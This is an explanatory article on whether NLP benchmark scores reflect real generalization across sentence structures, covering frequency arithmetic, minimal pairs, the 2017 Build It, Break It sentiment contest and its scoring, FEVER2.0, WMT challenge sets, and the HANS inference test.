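# Linguistically generalizable NLP and whether high benchmark scores survive changes in sentence structure

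## Why a high benchmark score can hide failures on rare sentence structures

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, such as programs that translate it, answer questions about it, or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. An NLP system is linguistically generalizable if it still works correctly on sentences structured differently from those in its training data. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the phrase for a workshop and contest. Their complaint was that systems did very well on standard tests but failed on reasonable sentences of an uncommon kind.

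Sentence structure is how the words in a sentence fit together, as opposed to which words it contains. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" have different structures but mean the same thing. "The cat chased the dog" uses the same words as the first sentence but means something different. A system that has learned English should treat the first two alike and the third differently. Nine years of research have given mixed evidence on whether a good test score shows that a system will do this. Older systems failed badly on some structures. Recent large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), score only slightly lower on average when sentence structure changes, but they are still inconsistent in places.

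### What a same-distribution test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare systems. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a benchmark from its task, which is the skill being tested, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. The benchmark tests that skill with one set of passages and questions and one marking rule, and there is no general way to prove that it represents the skill faithfully.

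Developers usually collect one set of items, often written by paid crowdworkers, and split it at random into a training set and a test set. This is a same-distribution test, which assumes that the items are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). It gives a good estimate of how often the system will be right on new items from the same source, but much weaker evidence about which rule the system follows, because any accidental pattern in the training set also turns up in the test set.

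Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true. Crowdworkers who have to contradict "the man is sleeping" often just insert "not", which they seldom need when they write a sentence that follows from the premise. The word therefore predicts the label "contradiction", and a system can score well by relying on it. This is a shortcut, a rule that works on most training items but is not the one the task calls for. It fails when the premise is "the man is awake" and the hypothesis is "the man is not sleeping", because the hypothesis contains "not" but follows from the premise.

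### The arithmetic of rare structures

Training adjusts a system so as to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on average. Suppose that a fraction p of the training items contains some structure. Then

total loss = (1 − p) × loss on common items + p × loss on rare items.

If p is 1% and the two losses start equal, halving the loss on the rare structure reduces the total loss about as much as cutting the loss on everything else by 0.5%. This creates only weak pressure to learn the structure. Late in training, when the common items are nearly perfect, the rare ones may make up most of the remaining loss. But a large network can reduce that loss by memorising those few items without learning the rule behind them.

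A test score weights each sentence structure by its share of the test items, so failures on a rare structure barely lower it. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, 100 of which contain the structure. A system that gets all 100 wrong and everything else right scores 99%. Another system that handles the structure perfectly but misses 150 common items scores 98.5% and ranks lower. Scores this high are also hard to tell apart because, according to Bowman and Dahl, reliably detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

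So a developer can neglect the structure with almost no effect on the training loss or the ranking. Ettinger and colleagues write that, under this model of learning, a sufficiently rare phenomenon is "not worth addressing". Their example is negation, which is infrequent enough that ignoring it typically adds little to the loss. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) make the same point about shortcuts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They found only 261 examples that contradict one such shortcut in a large NLI training set.

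Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested the first half of this argument. They trained a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text and measured its grammar on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical patterns. It scored 74.8% overall, but 20.9% on a pattern that depends on where "only" stands in a sentence with "ever", where guessing would give 50%. When they replaced 1% of the training text with generated documents containing about 3,000 sentences of that pattern, accuracy on it rose to 69.4%. The same treatment improved eight of the nine worst patterns, while unrelated generated text brought no comparable gain. Because the "only" pattern is one of 67, its 48.5-point gain adds about 0.7 points to the overall score.

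That is decent evidence that most of these failures occurred because the patterns were scarce in the training data, at least in one small model. Adding more ordinary text fixes them less reliably. Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2% overall but close to 50% on two of the same patterns.

Rare words show a similar effect. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) tested 16 small models on words sorted by their frequency in the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on rare words, and the models differed far more on these than on common words, so a test made of common words can miss which model is better. Breaking scores down by subgroup would expose this, but industry leaderboards rarely do it, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

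### The contrast with human learners

People seem to learn some sentence structures from little exposure, and the poverty of the stimulus argument relies on this. The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front and gets "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A simpler rule, "move the first auxiliary", works for most questions ("Can the dog swim?") but produces nonsense here. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) found that sentences that could teach a child the difference made up 0.22% of their material, and they cite an earlier estimate of under 0.1% of speech to children. Yet children of about four and a half and older consistently apply the structural rule.

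Many linguists infer from such cases that children are born with some grammatical knowledge, an inference known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four standard examples and concluded that none supported the argument. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that showing that children's input contains some evidence does not show that it contains enough. The argument about benchmarks does not depend on this dispute, because it relies only on the observation that people get these sentences right after hearing few of them.

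Models trained on about as much text as a child encounters still fall short of human performance. Yang and colleagues found above-chance generalisation from as little as 10 million words, which is evidence against the view that such generalisation requires innate knowledge of syntax, but their models gained less from further input than children do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, 2026) compared models trained on 100 million words or fewer and found none that consistently reached human level on any grammar benchmark. The best model scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with roughly 90% for an individual person. On question formation, the models scored barely above chance.

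### Linzen's proposal

Linzen's 2020 paper critiques the standard practice of pretraining a model on a corpus of any size, fine-tuning it (training it further) on data for a particular task, and testing it on data from the same source. Leaderboards that follow this practice compare systems pretrained on very different amounts of text. BERT, a Google model from 2018, was pretrained on 3.3 billion words. Google's T5, a year later, was pretrained on about 130 billion by Linzen's estimate, while a person hears fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 beat BERT by more than 20 points on the SuperGLUE benchmark and came within a point of untrained human annotators, and Linzen attributes the improvement mainly to scale.

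Linzen sketched an alternative called a "Generalization Leaderboard". All entrants would pretrain on the same moderately sized corpora, some below 100 million words, in several languages. Experts would write test items that describe correct performance and are designed so that shortcuts fail. Nobody would fine-tune on the benchmark, and every result would include a breakdown by task and linguistic phenomenon. Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards, which let groups with different skills divide the work, and granted that existing models were valuable in applications.

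Part of this proposal now exists in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023 with Linzen among its organisers and caps training text at 10 or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites Linzen's point about data quantity as one reason for the contest. The fourth edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), adds Dutch and Chinese and keeps some test tasks hidden until shortly before the deadline. The contest is looser than the proposal in that entrants may choose their own text within the cap and part of the evaluation still involves fine-tuning.

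### When a low weight is the right weight

If 1% of the sentences sent to a translation service contain some structure, and the service mistranslates all of those but gets the rest right, then 99% is the accuracy figure its owner needs. A test with the structure in half its items would badly understate how well the service works for its users.

Bowman and Dahl defend the same-distribution test. They accept that top-scoring systems fail simple checks, and they want benchmarks that cover the full range of language in use, but they reject tests assembled from whatever current models get wrong. Such tests guarantee low scores, since any imperfect system would score zero on a collection of its own mistakes. They also drop the phenomena that models already handle, and can reward a new system for making different errors instead of fewer. Bowman and Dahl also think that items written by experts favor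 the phenomena that experts already study.

The first objection does not apply to Linzen's proposal, because its items describe the task and do not target any particular system. The second objection still applies, because someone has to choose which structures to test.

Weighting structures by frequency still has drawbacks. An average counts every error equally, but missing a "not" in a dosage instruction matters more than most errors. Rare structures can also be common when taken together. If thirty of them each occur independently in 1% of sentences, about a quarter of all sentences contain at least one. A system that fails on all thirty will have a visibly poor score, but the score won't show the cause. Frequency is a sensible weight for predicting how often a product will fail, but a poor one for deciding whether a system has learned a rule of the language.

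### Three kinds of controlled change

A controlled test set avoids the frequency problem because its makers build items to isolate one linguistic property and hold the others fixed. The basic unit is the minimal pair, which in NLP is usually two sentences that differ in one small, deliberate way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, trace the term to the study of speech sounds, where it means two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, like "bat" and "pat". According to Ettinger and colleagues, a pair shows where a system's ability ends if the system gets one item right and the other wrong, and if the difference between the items is narrow enough to identify the cause.

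| Change | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording that keeps the meaning | The committee rejected the plan. | The plan was rejected by the committee. | Same answer to "Who rejected the plan?" |
| Small change that alters the meaning | The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | Different answers to "Who thanked someone?" |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical | The letters from my aunt are on the shelf. | The letters from my aunt is on the shelf. | Higher probability for the first |

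If a system answers correctly about the committee in one version and wrongly in the other, its answer depends on something that should not matter. Success on both versions proves less, because they contain nearly the same words, and a program that ignored word order could easily give the same correct answer twice.

That program must fail on the nurse and pilot pair, because the words are identical but the answers differ. Pairs with different meanings therefore test whether a system responds to a change that matters. They can miss the opposite fault, where a system changes its answer after any change to the sentence. Rewordings that keep the meaning are suited to catching that fault.

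In the example of the aunt's letters, the researcher checks which sentence the model makes more probable, without asking it a question. This shows whether the model's predictions follow the agreement rule, but a model that passes may not use its grammar in other tasks. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT did well on agreement tests yet scored 0% on inference items that only swapped subject and object. Bazin and colleagues also report the objection that the method is easier on models than on people, because people can judge a sentence without seeing the other one in the pair.

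### Scoring whole pairs

For the first two kinds of pair, a researcher can count correct answers or count pairs with both answers correct, which measures consistency. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how far the two can diverge. If *a* of the 2*n* answers on *n* pairs are correct, the number of fully correct pairs is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2, rounded down. For example, a system that gives 160 correct answers on 100 pairs has an accuracy of 80%. It gets 80 pairs fully correct if its 40 errors fall on 20 pairs, but only 60 if they are spread over 40 pairs.

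The kind of pair also affects how many pairs a system gets entirely right. Suppose a system gives the same answer to both halves of every pair. If the halves are rewordings with the same correct answer, the system could have 50% accuracy and get both halves right in 50% of pairs. If the halves have opposite correct answers, it would still have 50% accuracy but would never get both right.

Gardner and colleagues found such gaps when they made small edits that changed the meaning of items from ten existing datasets. A BERT model that judged film reviews scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews. It got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. People scored about 94% on either version, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder to judge.

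A parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, did much worse. It had to decide whether a phrase belonged with the verb or the noun in pairs of sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency" and "They demanded talks with local US commanders". Johnson and Marasović calculated that its average accuracy was about 55%. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 30% of pairs fully correct, but it got only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser almost always chose the same attachment for a given verb, noun and preposition, whatever words followed. A model tested on a reading-comprehension dataset got almost the same share of pairs correct, 17.6%, but its average accuracy was only 40%. Independent errors would produce a similar result, so the model's low pair score mostly reflects low accuracy rather than a fixed preference like the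 parser's.

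## The 2017 Build It, Break It contest

In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues tried to collect such pairs through a competition. The idea came from a panel discussion at a 2016 workshop, where the NLP researcher Chris Dyer said he could construct a failing example for any model built without linguistic knowledge. Most of the panel agreed, according to the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland. The organisers thought this casual agreement meant that experts saw a lot wrong with the usual same-distribution test.

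Allyson Ettinger, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé of Maryland and Emily Bender of the University of Washington organised the contest. They took the format from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a security contest that Maryland's cybersecurity centre launched in 2014 (UMIACS, *Daumé Co-Organizes Natural Language Processing Contest*). In the language edition, breaking a system meant making it give a wrong answer, and there was no fixing round.

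The teams presented their work on 8 September 2017 in Copenhagen, at the First Workshop on Building Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems. The call for papers, recirculated that June in *Deadline extended* (Bender, 2017), promised that at least one linguist would review every submission. Bender, Daumé and colleagues (2017) report in *Workshop on Building Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* that they accepted nine of 13 papers. Four described contest entries. The other five covered subjects as varied as Telugu sentiment data and predicting pronunciation from spelling, so most of the workshop's evidence about sentence structure comes from the contest.

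### Builders, breakers and one edited sentence

In the first phase, teams of "builders" made systems for a set task, using the organisers' training data or anything else they liked. They then ran these systems on new development sentences without seeing the right answers. In the second phase, teams of "breakers" had one week to study the resulting predictions and submit minimal pairs that they expected to make the systems fail. They had no access to the systems, so they had to guess at the weaknesses. In the third phase, the builders ran their unchanged systems on all the breakers' sentences, in shuffled order, and the organisers scored both builders and breakers.

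The main task was sentiment analysis, in which systems had to decide whether a sentence from a film review was favourable or unfavourable. The training set held 6,921 sentences from the website Rotten Tomatoes, plus 166,738 labelled phrases taken from them. Each sentence had a sentiment score between 0 and 1. The organisers treated scores up to 0.4 as negative and scores above 0.6 as positive, and discarded the sentences in between. They collected about 500 more sentences for the development predictions and about another 500 for the breakers to edit.

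The second task was to answer questions about who did what in a sentence. In one example, the sentence was about UCD becoming Dublin champions by beating St Vincents, and the system had to answer "Who beat someone?" with "UCD". This task had 5,149 training sentences from Wikipedia, with 814 for development and 814 for the breakers. A breaker might change "by beating" to "when they beat", hoping the system would answer "they".

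Every pair had to contain one unedited sentence from the supplied set and one edited version of it. The organisers wanted to keep the test close to the style of the training data so that the systems had a reasonable chance. An edit could reverse the correct label or leave it unchanged. In the organisers' example, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still favourable, but a simple system may treat "mad" as negative. The breakers supplied the correct labels for their own pairs.

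### How the scoring worked

A pair "breaks" a system if the system gets exactly one of the two sentences right, no matter which, because that is the result that marks the edge of its ability. The organisers' formula for a breaker's score was

breaker score = average over all systems of (accuracy on the development sentences × share of the breaker's pairs that break the system).

Suppose one system has 90% accuracy on the development sentences, another has 60%, and each breaker submits 100 pairs. If one breaker's pairs break the better system 40 times and the worse one 20 times, that breaker scores (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.20) / 2 = 0.24. A second breaker with the counts swapped scores (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. Both caused 60 breaks, but the first scores higher because breaking a more accurate system counts for more. The organisers published breakers' scores multiplied by 100.

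Builders got one score for the share of pairs that broke their system and another for its average F1 over all the test sentences, original and edited. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances how often a system is right when it assigns a label against how many sentences with that label it misses.

### Six systems and a halved percentage

Only two outside teams built sentiment systems. *Strawman* (Cho, 2017) describes a deliberately naive baseline. *BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017) describes two convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect telling sequences of three to five words, one trained on the labelled phrases and the other on whole sentences. The organisers chose three more systems: a bag-of-ngrams classifier, which adds up evidence from sequences of up to three words; the Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN), a more elaborate convolutional design; and the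 Recursive Neural Tensor Network (RNTN), the only entry built around syntax, which combines words step by step along a parse of the sentence.

The published shares of broken pairs, which run from 24% to 29%, are half what they should be. *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes the 99 pairs that the Ohio State University team submitted and reports that they broke the systems 72.6% of the time on average. Li and colleagues' percentages for the same pairs average 36.3%. One of them, 34.84%, matches 69 out of 198, the number of sentences in those pairs, but no whole number of pairs out of 99. The scorers evidently divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences. The same correction works for every other team's figures and gives a total of 287 pairs.

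| System | Average F1 | Published share broken | Pairs broken, out of 287 | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-based CNN | 0.518 | 24.39% | 140 | 48.8% |
| Bag-of-ngrams | 0.510 | 24.74% | 142 | 49.5% |
| DCNN | 0.483 | 25.09% | 144 | 50.2% |
| Strawman | 0.528 | 25.43% | 146 | 50.9% |
| RNTN | 0.457 | 25.96% | 149 | 51.9% |
| Sentence-based CNN | 0.490 | 28.57% | 164 | 57.1% |

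The error made the systems look more robust than they were. Li and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that only about a third of the breakers' examples fooled the systems, but the corrected average is slightly over half.

Five of the six systems are within nine pairs of each other, which is too close to rank them. The sentence-based CNN is further behind, but much of its deficit comes from the 42 pairs that its own developers submitted as breakers. They had used this network to practice breaking systems, and 33 of their pairs broke it, compared with 17 to 23 for each of the other systems. Of the remaining 245 pairs, 131 broke the CNN and 121 to 127 broke each of the others.

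The most awkward result for the field is that Strawman, a simple system, came first on F1 and finished only six pairs behind the best system on breaks. Its vocabulary is the 100,000 most frequent single words and two-word sequences in the training data. It turns each of these into a list of numbers, averages the lists for a sentence, and passes the result through one small layer of 32 units. The averaging discards all word order except between adjacent words. Cho trained five copies on a laptop, at 10 to 20 minutes each, and averaged their answers.

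RNTN, which uses parse trees, had the lowest F1, and Li and colleagues were surprised that neither it nor DCNN handled complicated grammar better. Some of RNTN's low score came from a mismatch in output format. Mahler and colleagues noticed that both systems seemed to label some sentences "neutral", which always counted as wrong because the contest had only two labels. The scores are therefore not a fair test of whether building in syntax helps.

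### The breakers' methods

Four teams attacked the sentiment systems. Two wrote their pairs by hand and two relied mainly on programs.

| Team | Method | Pairs | Average share of pairs that broke a system | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utrecht University | By hand | 49 | 74.5% | 31.17 |
| Ohio State University | By hand | 99 | 72.6% | 28.66 |
| University of Melbourne | Program, with human filtering | 42 | 51.2% | 19.28 |
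| VTeX, a company in Vilnius | Program, with human selection | 97 | 18.2% | 7.48 |

The published scores are halved, like the builders' percentages, which leaves the order of the teams unchanged. They also seem to depart from the organisers' formula, in which the weight is a system's accuracy on the development set. Mahler and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe the weight as the system's F1 on the original sentences. This F1 averaged 0.84 for Utrecht's pairs and 0.75 for Melbourne's. A breaker who began with easy sentences therefore earned more per break than one who began with hard ones.

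If a system is right on 80% of sentences and its errors are independent, it will break on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. Random guessing breaks on 50%, the most that independent errors can produce when a system is equally accurate on both halves. The hand-written pairs broke systems about three times in four, so the edits must have pushed the systems towards wrong answers. Consistent with this, Mahler and colleagues found that every system's F1 dropped sharply from the original sentences to the edited ones.

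A system that ignored the edits would break on every pair whose labels differ, or 87 of Ohio State's 99 pairs (88%). The real systems broke on 69% to 79% of the pairs. None of the 12 pairs with matching labels broke most of the systems. Both results suggest that the systems often gave an edited sentence the same answer as the original.

Melbourne's program learned by trial and error which words hurt the sentence-based CNN most when deleted, then looked for replacements in a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms. The team discarded weak attacks and garbled sentences, and corrected small grammatical errors. This left 42 usable pairs from 521 starting sentences, and Li and colleagues declined to call the method a success. VTeX trained networks to reproduce review sentences, hoping that a network trained on favourable reviews would rewrite a sentence favourably. Half the output contained placeholders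 for unknown words, and many of the other sentences came out unchanged. The team picked about 100 of the roughly 150 that had changed.

### Three pairs, system by system

Ettinger and colleagues report every system's answers for a small sample of pairs. The table shows three of these pairs, with + for favourable and − for unfavourable.

| System | "a little too willing" (−) / "just willing enough" (+) | "emotional power" (+) / "emotional pain" (+) | "fresh new work" (+) / "dull new work" (−) |
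| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawman | − − broken | + − broken | + + broken |
| Phrase-based CNN | − − broken | + + both right | − − broken |
| Bag-of-ngrams | − − broken | + − broken | + + broken |
| Sentence-based CNN | − − broken | + + both right | + − both right |
| DCNN | − − broken | + + both right | + + broken |
| RNTN | − − broken | − − both wrong | + − both right |

The first pair comes from Ohio State. The original review calls a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that is "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The edit changes "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which is supposed to make the review favourable. All six systems answered "unfavourable" both times. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not work out the effect of "just … enough" on a negative context, but a system that merely counted words like "repulsive"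 and "weird" would give the same answers. Ettinger and colleagues accept that firmer conclusions would need several pairs for each phenomenon.

Ohio State submitted at least one more pair of this type. It changed a film "too dumb to make the grade" to one "just dumb enough to make the grade", and five of the six systems got the edited version wrong. The second example adds some evidence, but both use insulting words, so neither shows whether a system handles "just enough" properly in a milder sentence.

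In the second pair, from Utrecht, a director creates moments of staggering "emotional power", which the edited version changes to "emotional pain". Both versions are praise. The pair broke two systems, Strawman and the bag-of-ngrams classifier, which depend most directly on individual words and short sequences. It probably gives the best diagnosis in the sample, since only one word changed, some systems handled the change, and the two that failed were the ones one would expect to fail.

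The third pair replaces "fresh" with "dull" in a sentence about new work in the horror genre. Strawman, the bag-of-ngrams classifier and DCNN called both versions favourable, while the phrase-based CNN called both unfavourable. All four count as broken, and the break rate does not distinguish between these opposite errors.

### Wrong twice, and not broken

RNTN got both halves of the power and pain pair wrong. Under the contest's rule this did not count as a break, so RNTN did as well on that measure as the three systems that got both halves right. A system that was wrong about everything would have a perfect break rate of zero. F1 was meant to catch this, but it was a separate score, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other. On Ohio State's pairs, RNTN broke less often than any other system, which Mahler and colleagues attributed to pairs where it got both halves wrong, mostly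 by answering neutral.

Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem three years later by counting only the pairs that a system gets fully right. However, that count doesn't separate pairs with one right answer from pairs with none, a distinction the organisers wanted because a pair that a system fails entirely gives little evidence of the edit's effect. Reporting all three outcomes (both right, one right, both wrong) would have served both purposes without any extra testing.

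### Doubtful labels and large edits

With two possible answers, correcting one label in a pair always reverses the verdict under this rule. A system that had one right answer now has two or none, and vice versa. Ettinger and colleagues thought some of the breakers' labels were questionable. They had made crowdworkers' labels available so that teams could check for serious disagreements, but they scored the systems against the breakers' labels.

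Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), the winning Utrecht team, write in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* that they judged a sentence partly by whether it would make them want to watch the film, and they warn that other people might judge differently. One of their originals credits a performer with a "smoldering, humorless intensity" that is "unnerving", which they labelled unfavourable. They changed "unnerving" to "hilarious" and labelled the result favourable. Many readers would take "unnerving" as praise for an intense performance and "hilarious" as mockery. If both labels should be reversed, the four systems that broke on this pair still break, but Strawman and the phrase-based CNN, which were scored as fully right, got both sentences wrong.

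Ohio State's pairs include a similar case. Mahler and colleagues labelled "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" as unfavourable, like the original without "not". No system broke on this pair. The team later admitted that the systems may simply have reacted to "worst movies of the year" in both sentences, and that it should have left such pairs out.

Many edits also changed too much to isolate the cause of a failure. The organizers had warned on the contest's web page that they used "minimal pair" more broadly than linguists do, and the breakers used that freedom. Ohio State turned "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" into "a grimly compelling horror film" to test whether systems know that grimness is bad in a romantic comedy but good in a horror film. But "compelling" is praise in any genre, so a system could get the edited version right without knowing anything about horror.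 Utrecht replaced "Shakespearean" with "EL James-ian" and, in the same sentence, Beckett and Dostoyevsky with Paulo Coelho, so a system that fails on that pair may have missed either change.

Some breaks had little to do with language. Utrecht added the grade "A+" to the end of a scathing sentence, and every system missed it. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected that the systems' preprocessing had removed the symbols. Ohio State similarly broke all six systems just by putting scare quotes around "terrific" in a line praising an actor. Cho's preprocessing deleted quotation marks from the training data, so Strawman could not learn what they can mean.

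### Words more than syntax

The contest is weaker evidence about sentence structure than the workshop's name suggests, because most of the edits the teams describe swap or insert words. Utrecht's most productive method was to add words such as "hardly", "barely" and "supposedly", which carry a judgement without being good or bad in themselves. Ohio State sorted its edits into four groups. Those that relied on implied meaning, such as sarcasm, broke systems most often. One of these edits changed "I think it's a sweet film" to "I think it's a film". Edits that relied on knowledge of the world, such as changing "light as a feather" to "light as a brick", broke systems least often.

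Even the group that Ohio State called morphological and syntactic consists largely of small wording changes, such as "convincing" to "unconvincing". That edit fooled four of the six systems. Li and colleagues judged that convolutional networks handled an added "not" or "un-" fairly well, but tended to miss a change from "more than" to "less than" or from "is" to "was". The two teams used different examples, and neither had enough of any one type to establish how well systems handle it.

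A few pairs do depend on structure. In one of Utrecht's, "Someone has to save us from Lawrence's onslaught of cinematic dross" becomes "Lawrence is someone who has saved us from an onslaught of cinematic dross". The words are nearly the same, but Lawrence changes from culprit to rescuer. Ohio State took a review that praised a film's sentiments but criticised its execution as lacking in cheer, and swapped the clauses on either side of "but" so the praise came last. The team labelled the result favourable, and four of the six systems got it wrong.

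The team made the same swap in "Big on slogans, but low on personality" and labelled both versions unfavourable. No system broke, but a program that ignored word order could have passed this test too.

The question-answering task would have been a better test of how systems handle sentence structure, since working out who beat whom depends on syntax in a way that judging a film good or bad often doesn't. The only system was the organisers' own, a simple statistical classifier that chose among phrases near the verb in a parse of the sentence. The only breaker team was Anderson, Blodgett and colleagues (2017), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose edits included changes of word order, "neither/nor" constructions and longer distances between related words. With one system and one breaker team there was little to compare, and Ettinger and colleagues discussed only the sentiment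 results.

### Lessons and successors

For future contests, Ettinger and colleagues wanted outsiders to check at least the labels that a builder or another breaker disputed. They also wanted a concrete definition of a minimal pair and a review of submissions against it. To attract more builders, they suggested a longer timetable, anonymous entries for people who did not want their systems broken in public, and adding a breaking round to contests that already had participants. They also considered letting breakers write both sentences of a pair from scratch.

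Mahler and colleagues asked for a larger pool of starting sentences. They had struggled to find 100 they could edit, and some constructions appeared so rarely that the team could test them only once or twice. They ran no significance tests, partly because they could not tell whether their examples were typical of the hard sentences that occur naturally. They also had no way to check that their edits sounded like real reviews. Odd sentences break a system more easily, but those failures are not evidence that it fails on reasonable sentences.

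The workshop seems to have had no second edition, but other contests adopted its format. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) cites the 2017 contest as a forerunner. In FEVER2.0, systems checked claims against Wikipedia, and breakers wrote claims to defeat the systems. The organisers ran the systems on a server where breakers could test small batches of claims, which reduced guesswork. They also checked the breakers' claims for grammar and correct labels, and multiplied each breaker's score by the share that passed. That share ranged from 65% to 85% for the three teams that qualified, which gives some idea of how many faulty items an unchecked contest might accept.

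Systems also ranked differently on the standard test and the breakers' claims in FEVER2.0. The system with the best standard score (68.5%) came third on the breakers' claims (35.8%). The system that came first on the breakers' claims (37.3%) had scored only 57.4% on the standard test, lower than every other entry except the organisers' baseline. But most of the attacks involved dates, arithmetic or facts spread over several pages, so the reversal is weak evidence about syntax in particular. FEVER2.0 also restored the fixing round. One team entered it and raised its score on the breakers' claims from 32.9% to 36.6%.

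The format has lasted longest in machine translation. In 2022, the organisers of the *Challenge Sets Subtask* at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, cited the 2017 contest as their inspiration. In the subtask, builders make metrics, which are programs that grade translations, and breakers submit a good and a faulty translation of the same sentence. In one example, a German sentence about shampoo uses a word that can mean "dandruff" or "flakes", and the metric should grade the translation with "dandruff" higher. Breakers name the phenomenon that each example tests. The organisers count how often a metric grades the good translation higher, so a metric cannot be wrong on both halves of a pair. WMT ran the subtask again in 2026, still with builders, breakers and a breaking round.

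## HANS, a test of inference models that rely on word overlap

Many constructions in the 2017 contest had only one or two sentence pairs, too few to show what a system had learned about them. Two years later, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) by generating 1,000 items from each of 30 sentence patterns. HANS targets three shortcuts that a model might learn from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, then a standard training set for natural language inference (NLI).

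To build MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote hypotheses for it. Each pair is labeled "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The premise "I live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", because the speaker might rent a flat.

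### Three rules that usually work

Each shortcut is a rule for answering "entailment" after comparing the words of the two sentences, without working out what either one means.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Where it works | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise, in any order | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
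| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

In the senator example, the words "the lawyer danced" appear in a row but do not form a grammatical unit, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". In the last example, "the actor slept" is a whole clause, but "if" leaves open whether the actor slept.

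The rules are nested, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of test items separate, so hypotheses in the lexical overlap group are never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and those in the subsequence group are never a constituent of it.

They had good reason to expect a model to learn these rules. Among MNLI's 392,702 training items, they counted 2,158 that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A model that applied the rule wherever it could, and got everything else right, would miss only those 261 items and score 99.93% on the training data. The corresponding counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule.

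The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. That leaves 128 exceptions, about one in every 3,000 training items.

The imbalance probably arose because crowdworkers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed a sentence that followed from it, as Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. But items with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set, so a model may be learning a looser tendency, such as answering "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. HANS results can't show whether a model relies on complete overlap or just high overlap,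 because every hypothesis in HANS overlaps completely with its premise.

### How the items were built

Each shortcut has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A template is a pair of sentence frames with slots, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. For example, "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", and "The [noun 2] [verb]" produces the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each template generates 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000, and "entailment" is the correct answer for exactly half of them.

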